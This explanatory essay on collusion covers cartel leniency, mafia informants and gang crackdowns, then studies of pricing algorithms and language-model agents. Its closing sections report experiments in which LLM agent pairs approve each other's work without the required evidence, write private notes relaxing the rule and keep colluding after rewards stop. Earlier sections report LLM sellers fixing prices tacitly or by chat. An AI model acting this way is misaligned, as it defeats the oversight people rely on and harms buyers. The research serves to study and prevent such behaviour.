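Nobody can count the cartels that authorities miss, so a rise in convictions could mean better detection or more crime. Miller (2009) addressed this problem in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* by modeling how cartels form and end. He applied the model to every American cartel indictment and similar formal charge from 1985 to 2005.

A simplified example shows how the timing of discoveries can indicate whether fewer cartels are forming. Suppose there are 100 cartels, and each year 10 new ones form and the authorities catch 10. If leniency doubles the detection rate from 10% to 20%, they catch 20 in the first year. The number of cartels then shrinks to 50, at which point the authorities again catch 10 a year. If the yearly catch falls below 10 and stays there, fewer new cartels must be forming. The inference is stronger if some cartels also end on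 their own, because better detection alone would then keep the yearly catch above its old level.

Cartel discoveries followed this pattern, jumping after the 1993 reform and later falling below their earlier level. Miller's statistical tests supported the view that leniency had improved both detection and deterrence. However, he compares only the periods before and after a single date in a single country. American courts also imposed larger fines and longer prison sentences during the 1990s, which could have deterred cartels even without leniency.

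Levenstein and Suslow studied a longer record of prosecuted American cartels and reached a more cautious conclusion. They found some association between the stronger amnesty policy and lower rates of cartel formation, but no significant effect on how often cartels broke up. The evidence that leniency discourages new cartels is therefore somewhat better than the evidence that it breaks up existing ones.

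### Italy's cooperating witnesses

A mafioso who reports his partners risks revenge as well as prison. *Accomplice-Witness and Organized Crime* (Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial that began in 1969, in which 64 men from the Sicilian town of Corleone faced charges over a war that had killed more than fifty people. No mafioso testified for the prosecution, and the court acquitted all 64 men. In the Maxi Trial, which ended in 1987, Tommaso Buscetta and another mafioso did testify, and the court convicted 360 of 474 defendants.

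In 1991 Italy increased the penalties for mafia members and offered lighter sentences and protection to those who gave useful information. More than a thousand had cooperated by 2013. Acconcia and colleagues looked first at murders, because the police learn of almost all of them, whether or not they catch the killer. Mafia murders rose to 719 in 1991, then fell to 119 by 2007. The ratio of mafia murders to other intentional murders fell from about 50% to about 20%.

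The end of one mafia war is unlikely to explain the decline in murders, because they rose and fell similarly in Naples, Reggio Calabria, Catania and Caserta, where different groups operate. A general fall in crime does not explain it either, since robberies of banks and post offices increased during the 1990s. But a drop in murders is not clear evidence of weaker mafias, because criminals can also kill less when they have agreed to share a market, as gangs did in Medellín and El Salvador.

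Acconcia and colleagues therefore also calculated the ratio of prosecutions to crimes the police had reported. This ratio can exceed 1 because a witness may tell prosecutors about crimes the police never recorded. In the provinces of Sicily, Calabria, Campania and Puglia, the ratio for mafia membership rose by 0.116 a year between 1993 and 2005. The ratio for membership of an ordinary criminal association, an offence the 1991 leniency law did not cover, rose by only 0.029 a year.

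The provincial figures begin two years after the law, so they cannot show whether the trend changed in 1991. Acconcia and colleagues acknowledge that the government may have moved resources into fighting the mafias at the same time, or passed the law because many mafiosi were already willing to defect. The law's effect is also hard to separate from the events of 1992, when the Sicilian Mafia murdered Giovanni Falcone and Paolo Borsellino, the judges who had prepared the Maxi Trial, and the state responded by sending soldiers to Sicily and isolating imprisoned bosses.

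Differences between districts provide more direct evidence. From 2000 to 2007, in the ten judicial districts with the strongest mafias, fewer mafiosi cooperated when courts acquitted a larger share of defendants in mafia trials. The cartel example predicts this, because staying silent is less risky when conviction is unlikely.

Some groups resisted the law much better than others. Of the 833 former accomplices in the protection programme in 2008, only 95 came from the 'Ndrangheta, which recruits blood relatives, so a witness often has to testify against his own family. Several of the most powerful bosses, including Totò Riina and Bernardo Provenzano of the Sicilian Mafia, refused to cooperate even though they faced life in prison.

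### When a cheap exit helps the guilty

Leniency can make crime more attractive by reducing the punishment that people expect when they join. In Acconcia and colleagues' model of a boss and a soldier, the boss can pay the soldier less because the soldier knows he can testify in return for a short sentence.

The same can happen in the cartel. Suppose the authorities investigate a quarter of all cartels and can convict 80% of those they investigate even if nobody confesses, so the chance of conviction is still 20%. With leniency, A and B both confess as soon as an investigation opens and pay an average of 5 each. Their expected fine when they form the cartel is then 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 instead of 2, so leniency makes collusion cheaper.

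Suppose instead that the authorities investigate 80% of cartels but can convict only a quarter of those without a confession. The chance of conviction is again 20%, but with leniency the expected fine rises to 0.8 × 5 = 4. Leniency is most useful when investigators have many suspicions but little proof. This fits the reply by the economists Massimo Motta and Michele Polo, whom Acconcia and colleagues credit with the first paper to address leniency explicitly. In 2003 they showed that reducing fines can be worthwhile even after an investigation has begun, if the authority does not yet have evidence.

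A second objection is that leniency gives criminals a way to punish partners who cheat. If A bribes an official who then keeps the money and does nothing, A can threaten to report him. Without leniency, the threat is hard to believe because A would go to prison too. If leniency leaves A facing only a small penalty, he might well report the official, so the official delivers what he promised. The economists Paolo Buccirossi and Giancarlo Spagnolo warned in 2006 that badly designed leniency could support corrupt deals in this way. Limiting leniency to the first person to report reduces the danger, because a partner who plans to cheat can protect himself by reporting first.

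Spagnolo's *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust* discusses proposals to go further and pay the first cartel member or manager who provides hard information about an undetected cartel. In the example, a reward of 2 would lead A to report B even if B stayed silent and continuing the cartel was worth 3, and B's fine of 10 would more than cover the reward.

*Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2009) tested these ideas in a laboratory, where participants played competing firms. Fines without leniency reduced the number of cartels but raised the prices that cartels charged, because participants reported cheats to punish them, even at their own expense. Leniency deterred more cartels but made the surviving ones more stable. Participants reported cartels systematically only when the experimenters offered rewards, and prices then fell. The experiment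 supports the second objection and Spagnolo's reply to it, although the participants risked much less than an executive who could go to prison.

The United States now pays individuals who report cartels. According to the US Department of Justice (2026), they can receive 15% to 30% of the money the government collects if the total is at least $1 million. Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that the first award, of $1 million, went to someone whose tip helped the government obtain a $3.28 million fine for bid-rigging and false bids from EBLOCK, which runs online auctions of used vehicles.

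Such rewards make a cartel depend on the silence of every employee who knows about it. If ten employees know and each has a 5% chance of reporting in a given year, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. A firm may therefore confess for fear that one of its own employees will report first, even if it trusts its rivals to stay silent.

### Why fewer firms confessed

*The future of leniency programmes* (Lapenta, 2023) reports that leniency applications fell by 65% between 2015 and 2021 across 51 jurisdictions, and by 58% among members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Applications were already 42% lower in 2019 than in 2015, so the decline began before the Covid-19 pandemic made it harder for authorities to raid offices.

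Part of the fall has since reversed. Authorities received 383 applications in 2023, the most since 2016, according to the OECD (2025). Applications then fell by 20% in 2024, according to OECD figures that exclude the United States. Evidence for 2025 is less complete. A&O Shearman's *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement* counts 26 cases involving leniency or immunity that authorities decided that year, up from 21 in 2024, but a case may begin years before it is decided.

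One possible reason for the earlier decline is that immunity from fines does not protect a firm from its customers' lawsuits. If reporting the cartel in the original example would expose A to damages of 4, staying silent is cheaper even if the cartel no longer makes any profit. France's competition authority asked lawyers and firms about shielding immunity recipients from these claims when victims can get compensation from other cartel members. LexBlog's *The French Competition Authority Publishes Its Third Study on the Leniency Procedure* (2026) reports that 67% of respondents were in favour. Some of the others feared that victims would go uncompensated, or that firms would use the rule to bankrupt their competitors.

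Authorities may also have relied too much on confessions. Lapenta cites a review of the European Commission's cartel decisions from 2006 to 2017, in which all but two of the investigations had started with an immunity applicant. If officials stop looking for cartels themselves and the chance of detection falls from 20% to 5%, the expected penalty for staying silent falls from 2 to 0.5, and firms have much less reason to confess. The European Commission's *Report on Competition Policy 2025* (2026) describes efforts to find cartels independently by screening markets for suspicious patterns, as well as a "significant number" of leniency applications.

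Applications may also have declined because leniency worked so well that fewer cartels were left to report. Lapenta considers this too optimistic, because some studies suggest that the share of cartels that go undetected is high and has hardly changed in decades. These studies depend on strong assumptions, so the decline alone does not show whether leniency was succeeding or failing.

### Removing leaders

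Police can also weaken a criminal coalition by arresting its leaders or sending troops into its territory. This can start a war between rival gangs, because their agreement reflected how strong each was before the crackdown.

Suppose A and B again share a territory worth 100 now and another 400 in the future, and a winner-takes-all war would cost each side 10. The police arrest A's leader, which reduces A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.4 until the group recovers. If B attacks now, it expects 0.6 × 500 − 10 = 290. Once A has recovered, it can expect 0.6 × 400 − 10 = 230 from fighting and will not accept less, so B can get at most 500 − 230 = 270 by keeping the peace and therefore attacks while A is weak.

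In this example the arrest is dangerous because its effect is temporary. If A's weakness were permanent, A would later settle for as little as 0.4 × 400 − 10 = 150, leaving up to 350 for B, and the two could redraw their borders without a war.

Arrests can also create new disputes. A successor may not honour his predecessor's promises, and rivals cannot be sure how strong he is. If three groups each split in two, the number of pairs that could fight rises from 3 to 15. The Sinaloa Cartel split and fought a destructive civil war after Ismael Zambada was abducted and arrested.

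The economist Melissa Dell studied crackdowns in *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (2015). President Felipe Calderón began a military campaign against drug traffickers in December 2006, and mayors from his party, the PAN, tended to support it. Voters might have chosen the PAN in places where violence was already rising, so Dell compared only towns where the PAN narrowly won an election in 2007 or 2008 with towns where it narrowly lost. Chance largely decides such elections, so the two groups should have been similar beforehand.

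Drug-related killings rose substantially after the PAN's narrow mayoral victories, and most of the victims were involved in the drug trade. Dell's evidence suggests that rivals were trying to seize territory from traffickers whom the crackdowns had weakened. She also modelled traffickers as choosing the cheapest route through Mexico's road network to the United States. When a PAN victory made one route more difficult, traffic shifted to the alternatives the model predicted, and violence rose there too. The results are strong evidence that electing these mayors caused violence, but they do not separate the effect of arrests from the effects of everything else the mayors did.

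*The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* (2015), by Gabriela Calderón, Gustavo Robles and colleagues, compared places where the authorities had captured or killed a criminal organization's leader with combinations of other places that had previously had similar levels of violence. Killings among traffickers rose, mostly within six months, while homicides in the rest of the population stayed higher for longer. Removing lieutenants seemed to increase violence only in places on trafficking routes. However, the government did not choose its targets at random. If it went after leaders whose groups were already about to fight, some of this violence would have happened anyway.

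The police may still have reason to arrest gang leaders, and they can make it less profitable for rivals to exploit an arrest. Under focused deterrence, officials warn gang leaders that any future killing will bring swift and severe punishment. If this raised the cost of war in the example from 10 to 30 for each side, B would expect 270 from attacking but could get up to 290 from peace, because A would later settle for 210. Peace would therefore be possible. The Modern War Institute article on Medellín reports that comparisons between American cities with and without this approach suggest it is somewhat effective. The article also warns that mass arrests often move the centre of a gang's power into the prisons instead of destroying it.

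### Making collusion harder to start

Organisations can also arrange work and contracts so that fewer people can collude. One common method is to separate duties. If one official orders goods, confirms their delivery and pays for them, he can pay a friend's company for goods that never arrive. When the jobs are split among three officials, he needs two accomplices. If each colleague independently has a 20% chance of agreeing, the chance that both agree is 4%. Anyone who refuses may also report him.

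Organisations also rotate staff, because colleagues who work together for years may learn whom they can trust. Rotation lowers the discount factor of a corrupt official and his partner, as the risk of arrest does for two smugglers. If they know the transfer date in advance, they also have a last round in which neither has a reason to keep a promise. Participants in a 2004 bribery experiment by the economist Klaus Abbink paid significantly smaller bribes when their partners kept changing than when their partners stayed the same. However, a new official knows less about the work and may be easier for contractors to mislead.

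Auction rules can make it more profitable to cheat on a bid-rigging agreement. Suppose two builders, A and B, can each do a job at a cost of 60, and they agree that A will win it by bidding 100 while B bids higher. In an open auction, if B bids 99, A can see it and immediately bid less, so B gains nothing by cheating. If each submits one sealed bid, B can win by bidding 99 and earn 39 before A can respond. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* reports that competition specialists often recommend sealed bids for this reason.

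Open auctions also let bidders communicate. In *What Really Matters in Auction Design* (2002), the economist Paul Klemperer describes Germany's 1999 sale of ten blocks of radio spectrum for mobile phones. Each new bid on a block had to be at least 10% above the last. The phone company Mannesmann opened by bidding 18.18 million marks per megahertz on five blocks and 20 million on the other five. Its rival T-Mobil noticed that adding 10% to 18.18 gives almost exactly 20 and took this as an offer to split the spectrum at that price. T-Mobil bid 20 million on the five cheaper blocks, Mannesmann did not respond, and the auction ended after two rounds.

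Even with sealed bids, firms can punish a cheat at the next auction, so the time between auctions also matters. If the two builders share the work equally, each needs a discount factor of about 0.5 between auctions to keep to the agreement. With a yearly factor of 0.9, they can easily sustain it if a contract comes up every month, but not if a single large contract comes up every seven years, because the factor between auctions is then only about 0.48. However, small firms may be unable to bid for large contracts, which leaves fewer competitors.

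Other measures limit what rivals know about each other or bring in new competitors. The European Commission made container shipping companies stop announcing price increases they were not committed to, because the announcements could help them coordinate. In France, three mobile phone companies had avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth, Free Mobile, entered the market in 2012. The three then launched low-cost brands to keep their customers.

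Some governments also require bidders to sign a certificate that they set their prices independently. This can make firms that collude easier to prosecute, because the government can charge them with making a false statement.

Measures against collusion can conflict with measures against corruption. Publishing every bid helps journalists and losing bidders notice when an official has favoured a friend, but it also shows a cartel's members whether anyone has broken their agreement. A buyer can instead publish less detail and give the full bids to an independent auditor, though this works only if the auditor is not involved in the corruption or the cartel.

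## Price collusion by algorithms and language models

Firms that leave pricing to software may end up charging close to what a cartel would, even if they never discuss prices with a rival. This can happen because some pricing programs learn by trial and error that undercutting a rival is unprofitable.

### How a Q-learning agent sets prices

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) gave the first clear demonstration of collusion by pricing algorithms, using a simple learning method called Q-learning. A Q-learning agent keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit, with later profits discounted, from taking that action in that situation and choosing well afterwards. In the paper's two-seller market, the situation is the pair of prices charged in the previous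 period. Each seller can choose among 15 prices, so the table has 225 rows and 15 columns, for a total of 3,375 cells.

The agent usually picks the price with the highest value in the current row, but sometimes tries a random one. After each period it revises the cell it has just used:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next row),

where δ is the discount factor and α, the learning rate, sets how much weight the latest experience gets.

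Suppose both sellers have been charging a high price, and the agent's cell for undercutting holds a value of 650. The agent undercuts and earns 36, rather than the 33 it would have earned by keeping its price. But the rival usually responds with a price cut of its own, so the best cell in the next row has a value of only 600. If α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95, the new value for undercutting is 0.85 × 650 + 0.15 × (36 + 0.95 × 600), or about 643. After enough such revisions, undercutting has a lower value than keeping the price high, and the agent stops undercutting.

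Nobody tells the agent how demand works or instructs it to cooperate. It starts by choosing prices almost entirely at random and experiments less over time. With the settings that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, it picks a random price about two thirds of the time after 100,000 periods, but only about 2% of the time after a million.

### The forced price cut

In the simulated market, each unit costs 1 to produce. The two products are similar but not identical, so a slightly cheaper seller does not win every customer. If each seller chose its best price for a single period, given the other's price, both would charge about 1.47. A monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.92. Calvano and colleagues measured how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits the agents captured. Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, the average share ranged from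 70% to 90%. In the main case it was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

These profits could have come from poor learning instead of collusion. Calvano and colleagues point to an earlier simulation in which Q-learning agents restricted output even when they had no memory of past actions and ignored future profits. Such agents cannot punish a rival or be deterred by punishment, so they had probably failed to learn which output earned them the most. A firm would soon replace software that earned less than it could. Following the economist Joseph Harrington, Calvano and colleagues reserve the word "collusion" for high prices sustained by a scheme of rewards and punishments.

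They looked for such a scheme by waiting until the agents' behaviour had settled, forcing one agent to cut its price for a single period, and then letting both follow their learned strategies again. The other agent responded by cutting its price too. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, it cut its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, regardless of the size of the forced cut. Prices then rose back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the total discounted profit of the agent that made it by 3% to 4% on average, and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

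After a small forced price cut, both agents charged even less than the cheating agent had just charged. This makes sense only as punishment and is hard to explain as a disturbed system settling back down. The cheating agent lowered its price as soon as it regained control, before its rival had reacted, so its table already reflected the coming price war. When Calvano and colleagues removed the agents' memory or made them care little about the future, most of the extra profit disappeared, as the theory of repeated games predicts.

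### Training time and unfamiliar rivals

With mid-range settings, the agents' behaviour took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if sellers changed their prices every five minutes. For much of that time, the agents would be charging real customers random prices.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise long before learning is complete, and that a firm could train its software in a simulation, where a whole session takes seconds. But an agent trained in a simulation will meet a rival it did not train with. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained agents with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. With further training, the gain recovered most of that loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. The agents' strategies were therefore mostly specific to one partner, though they gave the agents a head start with the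 next.

These results show that collusion is possible without communication, but they provide little evidence about whether real firms' software colludes. Calvano and colleagues note that firms rarely disclose how their pricing programs work.

### German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market is *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024). German petrol stations must report every price change to the authorities, and pricing software that learns from data became widely available to them in about 2017. No public record shows which stations bought it, so Assad and colleagues inferred adoption from sudden, lasting shifts in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these shifted at about the same time.

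Margins rose at gas stations that adopted the pricing software, but only if they had competitors nearby, which suggests that the software was not simply better at judging what drivers would pay. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted it, by 28% according to a 2020 version of the study. The rise took about a year to begin, as one would expect if the programs had to learn to avoid undercutting each other.

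Stations may have adopted pricing software because their margins were about to rise anyway. To address this, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted, since a brand's national decision should not depend on local conditions at one station. They may still have misclassified some stations, and they could not force a price cut to see how the software would respond. Fast software could also raise margins without learning to punish price cuts. If a program simply matches a rival's price cut within minutes, the rival has little time to profit from it, so undercutting becomes less attractive.

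### Language models and the wording of instructions

Language models remove the need for long training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024; revised 2026) reports an experiment in which separate agents running OpenAI's GPT-4 set the prices of two sellers, in a market almost identical to the one Calvano and colleagues used. In each of 300 periods, each agent saw recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself, then set a price. The agents could not communicate, and nobody told them that their competitor was a computer.

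All the agents were told to maximise long-run profit, but the instructions came in two versions. One added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability", and the other added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Prices rose above the competitive level with both, but the first version led to significantly higher prices and near-monopoly profits. The second version gave the agents no new information, since agents with the first version answered yes every time Fish and colleagues asked them whether a lower price would sell more.

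The wording of the prompt also affected profits in auctions where two agents repeatedly bid for an item worth the same to both. Agents reminded that lower bids mean lower payments made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, while agents reminded that higher bids win more often made 0.6%. Neither reminder could reasonably be read as an instruction to collude.

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the pricing experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and the first version of the instructions. The average price was 1.79, and the sellers captured about 43% of the extra profit available to a monopolist. That share was lower than GPT-4's with the same instructions, but after two years of progress in the models, prices were still above the competitive level.

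### Whether language models punish price cuts

The evidence of punishment is weaker for language models than for Q-learning. Fish and colleagues looked at how each agent responded to ordinary movements in its rival's price. With the first version of the instructions, when one agent's price was 10 cents lower, the rival cut its own price by about 1 cent in the next period. With the second version, the response was about a fifth as large and barely distinguishable from zero.

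A response this mild would not deter a seller that could calculate the profit from undercutting. Suppose both sellers charge 1.80 and one drops to 1.60 for a single period. By the experiment's demand formula, it earns about 11% more in that period. The other seller then lowers its price by about 2 cents and gradually raises it again, which costs the first seller only about half of its gain. An average may hide harsher responses to a large, deliberate cut, but on these figures undercutting would have been profitable.

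The agents may have kept prices high because they expected that cutting them would start a price war, whether or not it would have. To test this, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised its next price by about 5% of a monopolist's mark-up over cost, and sentences about undercutting lowered it by a similar amount. The written reasoning therefore affected prices, although the effect was small and the replacement also erased the agent's other notes.

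Nobody knows where the caution comes from. The models were trained on a great deal of text about business, including warnings against price wars, so they may be reluctant to undercut from the start rather than learn that reluctance from a rival's behavior. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) ran into this problem with the newer GPT-6-Luna. In a pilot that used the instructions from Fish and colleagues, agents with no history had no competitive price to return to, so Cahyono could not tell whether collusion was persisting or had never been needed to keep prices high.

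Shoppers pay the same whether prices stay high because sellers punish price cuts or because their models charge high prices by default, but the remedies differ. Preventing sellers from seeing each other's prices weakens collusion that relies on punishment, but does not stop a model that would have charged a high price anyway.

### Mixed agents and more sellers

In most of these experiments, the sellers used identical agents, but real competitors may use different ones. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the agents one feature at a time in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using a version of the open model DeepSeek-R1 in the same kind of market. They ran each combination ten times, for up to 1,000 periods. They instructed "patient" agents to use a discount factor of 0.95 and "short-sighted" agents to use 0. The percentages compare the average price with 1.47, the competitive price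 for two sellers.

| Sellers | Average price | Above 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | 1.47 | 0% |
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two, one of which cannot see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Two patient, a larger and a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |
| Patient language model and a Q-learning agent that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Three patient | 2.00 | 36% |
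| Four patient | 1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient | 1.51 | 3% |

Differences in patience and information weakened collusion, as they do in cartels, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model led in setting the price and the smaller one followed, though they took more than twice as long to settle as two models of equal size. The language model never reached a stable arrangement with a Q-learning agent, which could not interpret its attempts to signal cooperation. Keppo and colleagues connect this with the German finding that margins rose only when all the local rivals had adopted pricing software, and suggest that a market with varied algorithms may be safer for buyers.

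Comparing the prices charged by three or more sellers with 1.47 understates the overcharge, because competition among more sellers should push the price lower. If nothing else about the market changed, the demand formula gives competitive prices of about 1.37 for three sellers, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five. Three sellers charged 46% more than that, four charged 23% more and five charged 15% more. The three sellers' price of 2.00 is also exactly what a monopolist owning all three products would have charged. Adding sellers did slow coordination, and the five never settled on a common price, so their high prices may reflect confusion more than collusion.

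Sellers may also use the same model without planning to. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) shows mathematically how collusion can become easier when two sellers rely on one pre-trained model. If the model tends to recommend high prices, both sellers get similar advice, and neither has to learn anything about the other.

### Dividing markets without being told to

Firms can also avoid competing by selling different products. Suppose two firms can each make two products at no cost, and each product's price is 12 minus the total number of units of it on the market. If both firms sell both products, each makes 4 units of each product, the price is 4, and each firm earns 16 + 16 = 32. If each firm takes one product for itself, it makes 6 units, raises the price by 50% to 6, and earns 36.

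Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* that language-model agents running such firms divided the products between themselves, although nobody had told them to and they could not talk to each other. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) started from this market and tested two ways of preventing the division. They used six pairings of models, three of which combined different models, and ran each condition 90 times.

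In one condition, the agents' instructions banned collusion, but this brought no reliable improvement. In another, a separate program monitored public market results for signs of coordination and imposed penalties from a published list, which also explained how a firm could regain good standing. The program did not directly change the firms' decisions. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without any rules and in 5.6% of runs with enforcement.

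A ban that nobody enforces leaves the payoffs unchanged, as promises do in the prisoner's dilemma. The comparison somewhat favours enforcement, however, because the program and the researchers both used market results to identify collusion, and agents could have learned to avoid only the signs that brought penalties. A written ban may also work better in other settings, since Keppo and colleagues found that agents based on GPT-5-mini responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion.

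When language models can message each other, they often collude openly. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes simulated auctions in which sellers were told to maximise profit and could use a chat channel. Models from every major developer used the channel to agree on minimum prices. One agent proposed that all sellers ask for 63 in the next round, with "no undercutting". Fish and colleagues cite a similar result from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, and warn that their own experiment may understate the problem because its agents could communicate only through prices.

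### What counts as an agreement

Competition law covers collusion through chat messages much more easily than collusion between agents that don't communicate. The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Sellers who watch each other's prices and independently decide not to undercut each other do not break it, even if buyers pay as much as they would to a cartel. According to Calvano and colleagues, the law tolerates this partly because such silent coordination was thought to be extremely difficult for people.

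People who agree to fix prices are not protected by using software to carry out the agreement. In 2015 David Topkins, an online poster seller, pleaded guilty to fixing prices with competitors in a scheme that used algorithms. But two merchants who each ask a language model for prices may have no agreement with each other. They may even have checked that the model would not lead them to collude. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a user to collude with other sellers, it replied that it would not.

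American authorities have concentrated on companies that supply pricing software to competitors. In August 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that it based the recommendations on confidential data from competing landlords. The Sugar Institute's staff had also collected rivals' private figures, but they sent back totals rather than suggested prices. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' current private data to recommend rents, and could train its models on such data only if it was at least a year old. Keppo and colleagues found that prices fell when one agent could no longer see its rival's prices, which they see as support for this approach.

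Competitors' use of the same pricing software is not enough to break the law. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled in favour of Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing program. The hotels had not pooled confidential information through it and were free to ignore its recommendations. Some states have since tightened their rules. A California law in force since January 2026 prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing others to follow its recommendations, and makes it easier to bring a case. New York has restricted landlords' use of software that combines data from several owners to recommend rents.

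European Union law reaches somewhat further because it forbids "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In the Eturas case of 2016, the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system had sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on online discounts. The Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines say that competitors may break the law by passing sensitive information through a shared pricing tool, and that a firm is responsible for what its algorithm does. But European law also lets a firm adapt to what it sees its rivals doing, so it is hard to prosecute firms whose separate programs only observe public prices.

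Calvano and colleagues suggest a partial answer. Authorities can demand a pricing program, put it in a simulated market and cut a rival's price to see whether the program punishes the rival, a test they cannot run on a human manager's past decisions. With language models, they would also need the exact model and prompt, since a few harmless-looking words can change the result. American prosecutors have begun to say that firms should run such tests themselves. "'The model did it' is not compliance," Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official, told a conference of competition lawyers in May 2026.

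## AI agents that collude against a check on their work

When pricing agents collude, they harm buyers. AI agents can also collude against the people who rely on them to check each other's work. Developers have agents do this because nobody can read everything that AI systems produce, but the check is worthless if the agents approve each other's work without looking at the evidence.

### Two reviewers and an impossible rule

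*Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) introduces a game in which two language-model agents collude against a check on their work. The agents, Alice and Bob, play ten episodes and remember all the earlier ones. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same game and describes the steps of an episode. Alice and Bob first do separate tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of code contains a bug. They then exchange five rounds of messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. They may accept it only if they have received the other's complete work log. A log is typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, but each message can contain only 200, so each agent can send at most 1,000 characters. The complete log therefore never arrives, and the rule requires both agents to reject each other's work.

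The rewards favour accepting work without evidence. Each agent gets 10 points if its verdict on the other's work is right, and another 10 if the other's verdict on its own work is right. In the runs that Luo and colleagues examined most closely, about 87% of the work was correct, so an agent that accepts without evidence earns an average of 8.7 points from its verdict, while one that rejects earns 1.3. After each episode, the agents learn whether their verdicts were right and write a private note for later. An agent that followed the rule by rejecting work without evidence usually learns that its verdict was wrong.

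Across ten models, Alice and Bob both accepted without the log at least once in 93.6% of runs. The agents followed the rule at first. Luo and colleagues found that 98 of 100 agents based on Qwen3.6 wrote a note relaxing it before they first broke it. One wrote, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing". On ten of the task sequences, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted ranged from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks and still colluded in 82% of episodes, so skill at the tasks did not prevent collusion.

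This fits the definition of collusion, because whoever set up the game relies on Alice and Bob to check each other, and faulty work gets through when they stop. But colluding is much easier for them than for a cartel. A seller in a cartel can gain by undercutting the others, whereas Alice gets more points by accepting Bob's work whether or not he accepts hers. The two agents need no trust, threats or even an agreement, so the game shows how agents can drift into breaking a rule together, but not whether they could resist a temptation to betray each other.

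The agents are also instructed to maximise their reward while following the rule, and in this game they cannot do both. A human reviewer in the same position might also settle for a summary. It would be more worrying if the agents still did this after the reward was removed or when the log could be sent.

### Changing one thing at a time

Cahyono tested this with a version of the game that had only code-checking tasks and two rounds of messages. For each of three models, he saved 15 histories at the point where both agents had accepted without the log for the second time. He then resumed each history several times, with a different change each time. Continuations of the same history differ only in that change and in the randomness of the models' answers, so comparing them shows the effect of the change. The table gives the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted without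 the log.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty for accepting | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
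| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude at all, so the reward was necessary to start the collusion. But most colluding pairs continued even after they were notified that the reward had stopped and that the rule still applied.

The penalty took 10 points from an agent each time it accepted without the log, while the ordinary rewards continued. An agent that accepted therefore got 0 points for correct work and −10 for faulty work, and one that rejected got 0 or 10. Accepting never earned more than rejecting, yet the unexplained penalty had no significant effect. The agents had only four episodes to work out why their rewards had fallen. An audit message that named the violation greatly reduced collusion by GPT-6-Luna but had much less effect on the other two models.

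If the reward had stopped, replacing one agent ended the pair's collusion. The remaining agent still accepted without the log in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini, but the newcomer never did. If the reward continued, the newcomer learned to do this too, and the pair often colluded again. With GPT-6-Luna, collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. With Gemini, it returned in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15. New DeepSeek pairs always colluded within five episodes, so keeping an old member could not speed this up. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was based on a different model.

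Loyalty to a partner does not explain these results. When Cahyono told GPT-6-Luna that it had a new partner with no memory of earlier episodes, the model accepted unverified work in 106 of 146 verdicts, compared with 107 of 146 when it did not know. Each agent had apparently concluded that a summary was good enough, whoever sent it. The agents did not need to test a new partner first, as a smuggler would.

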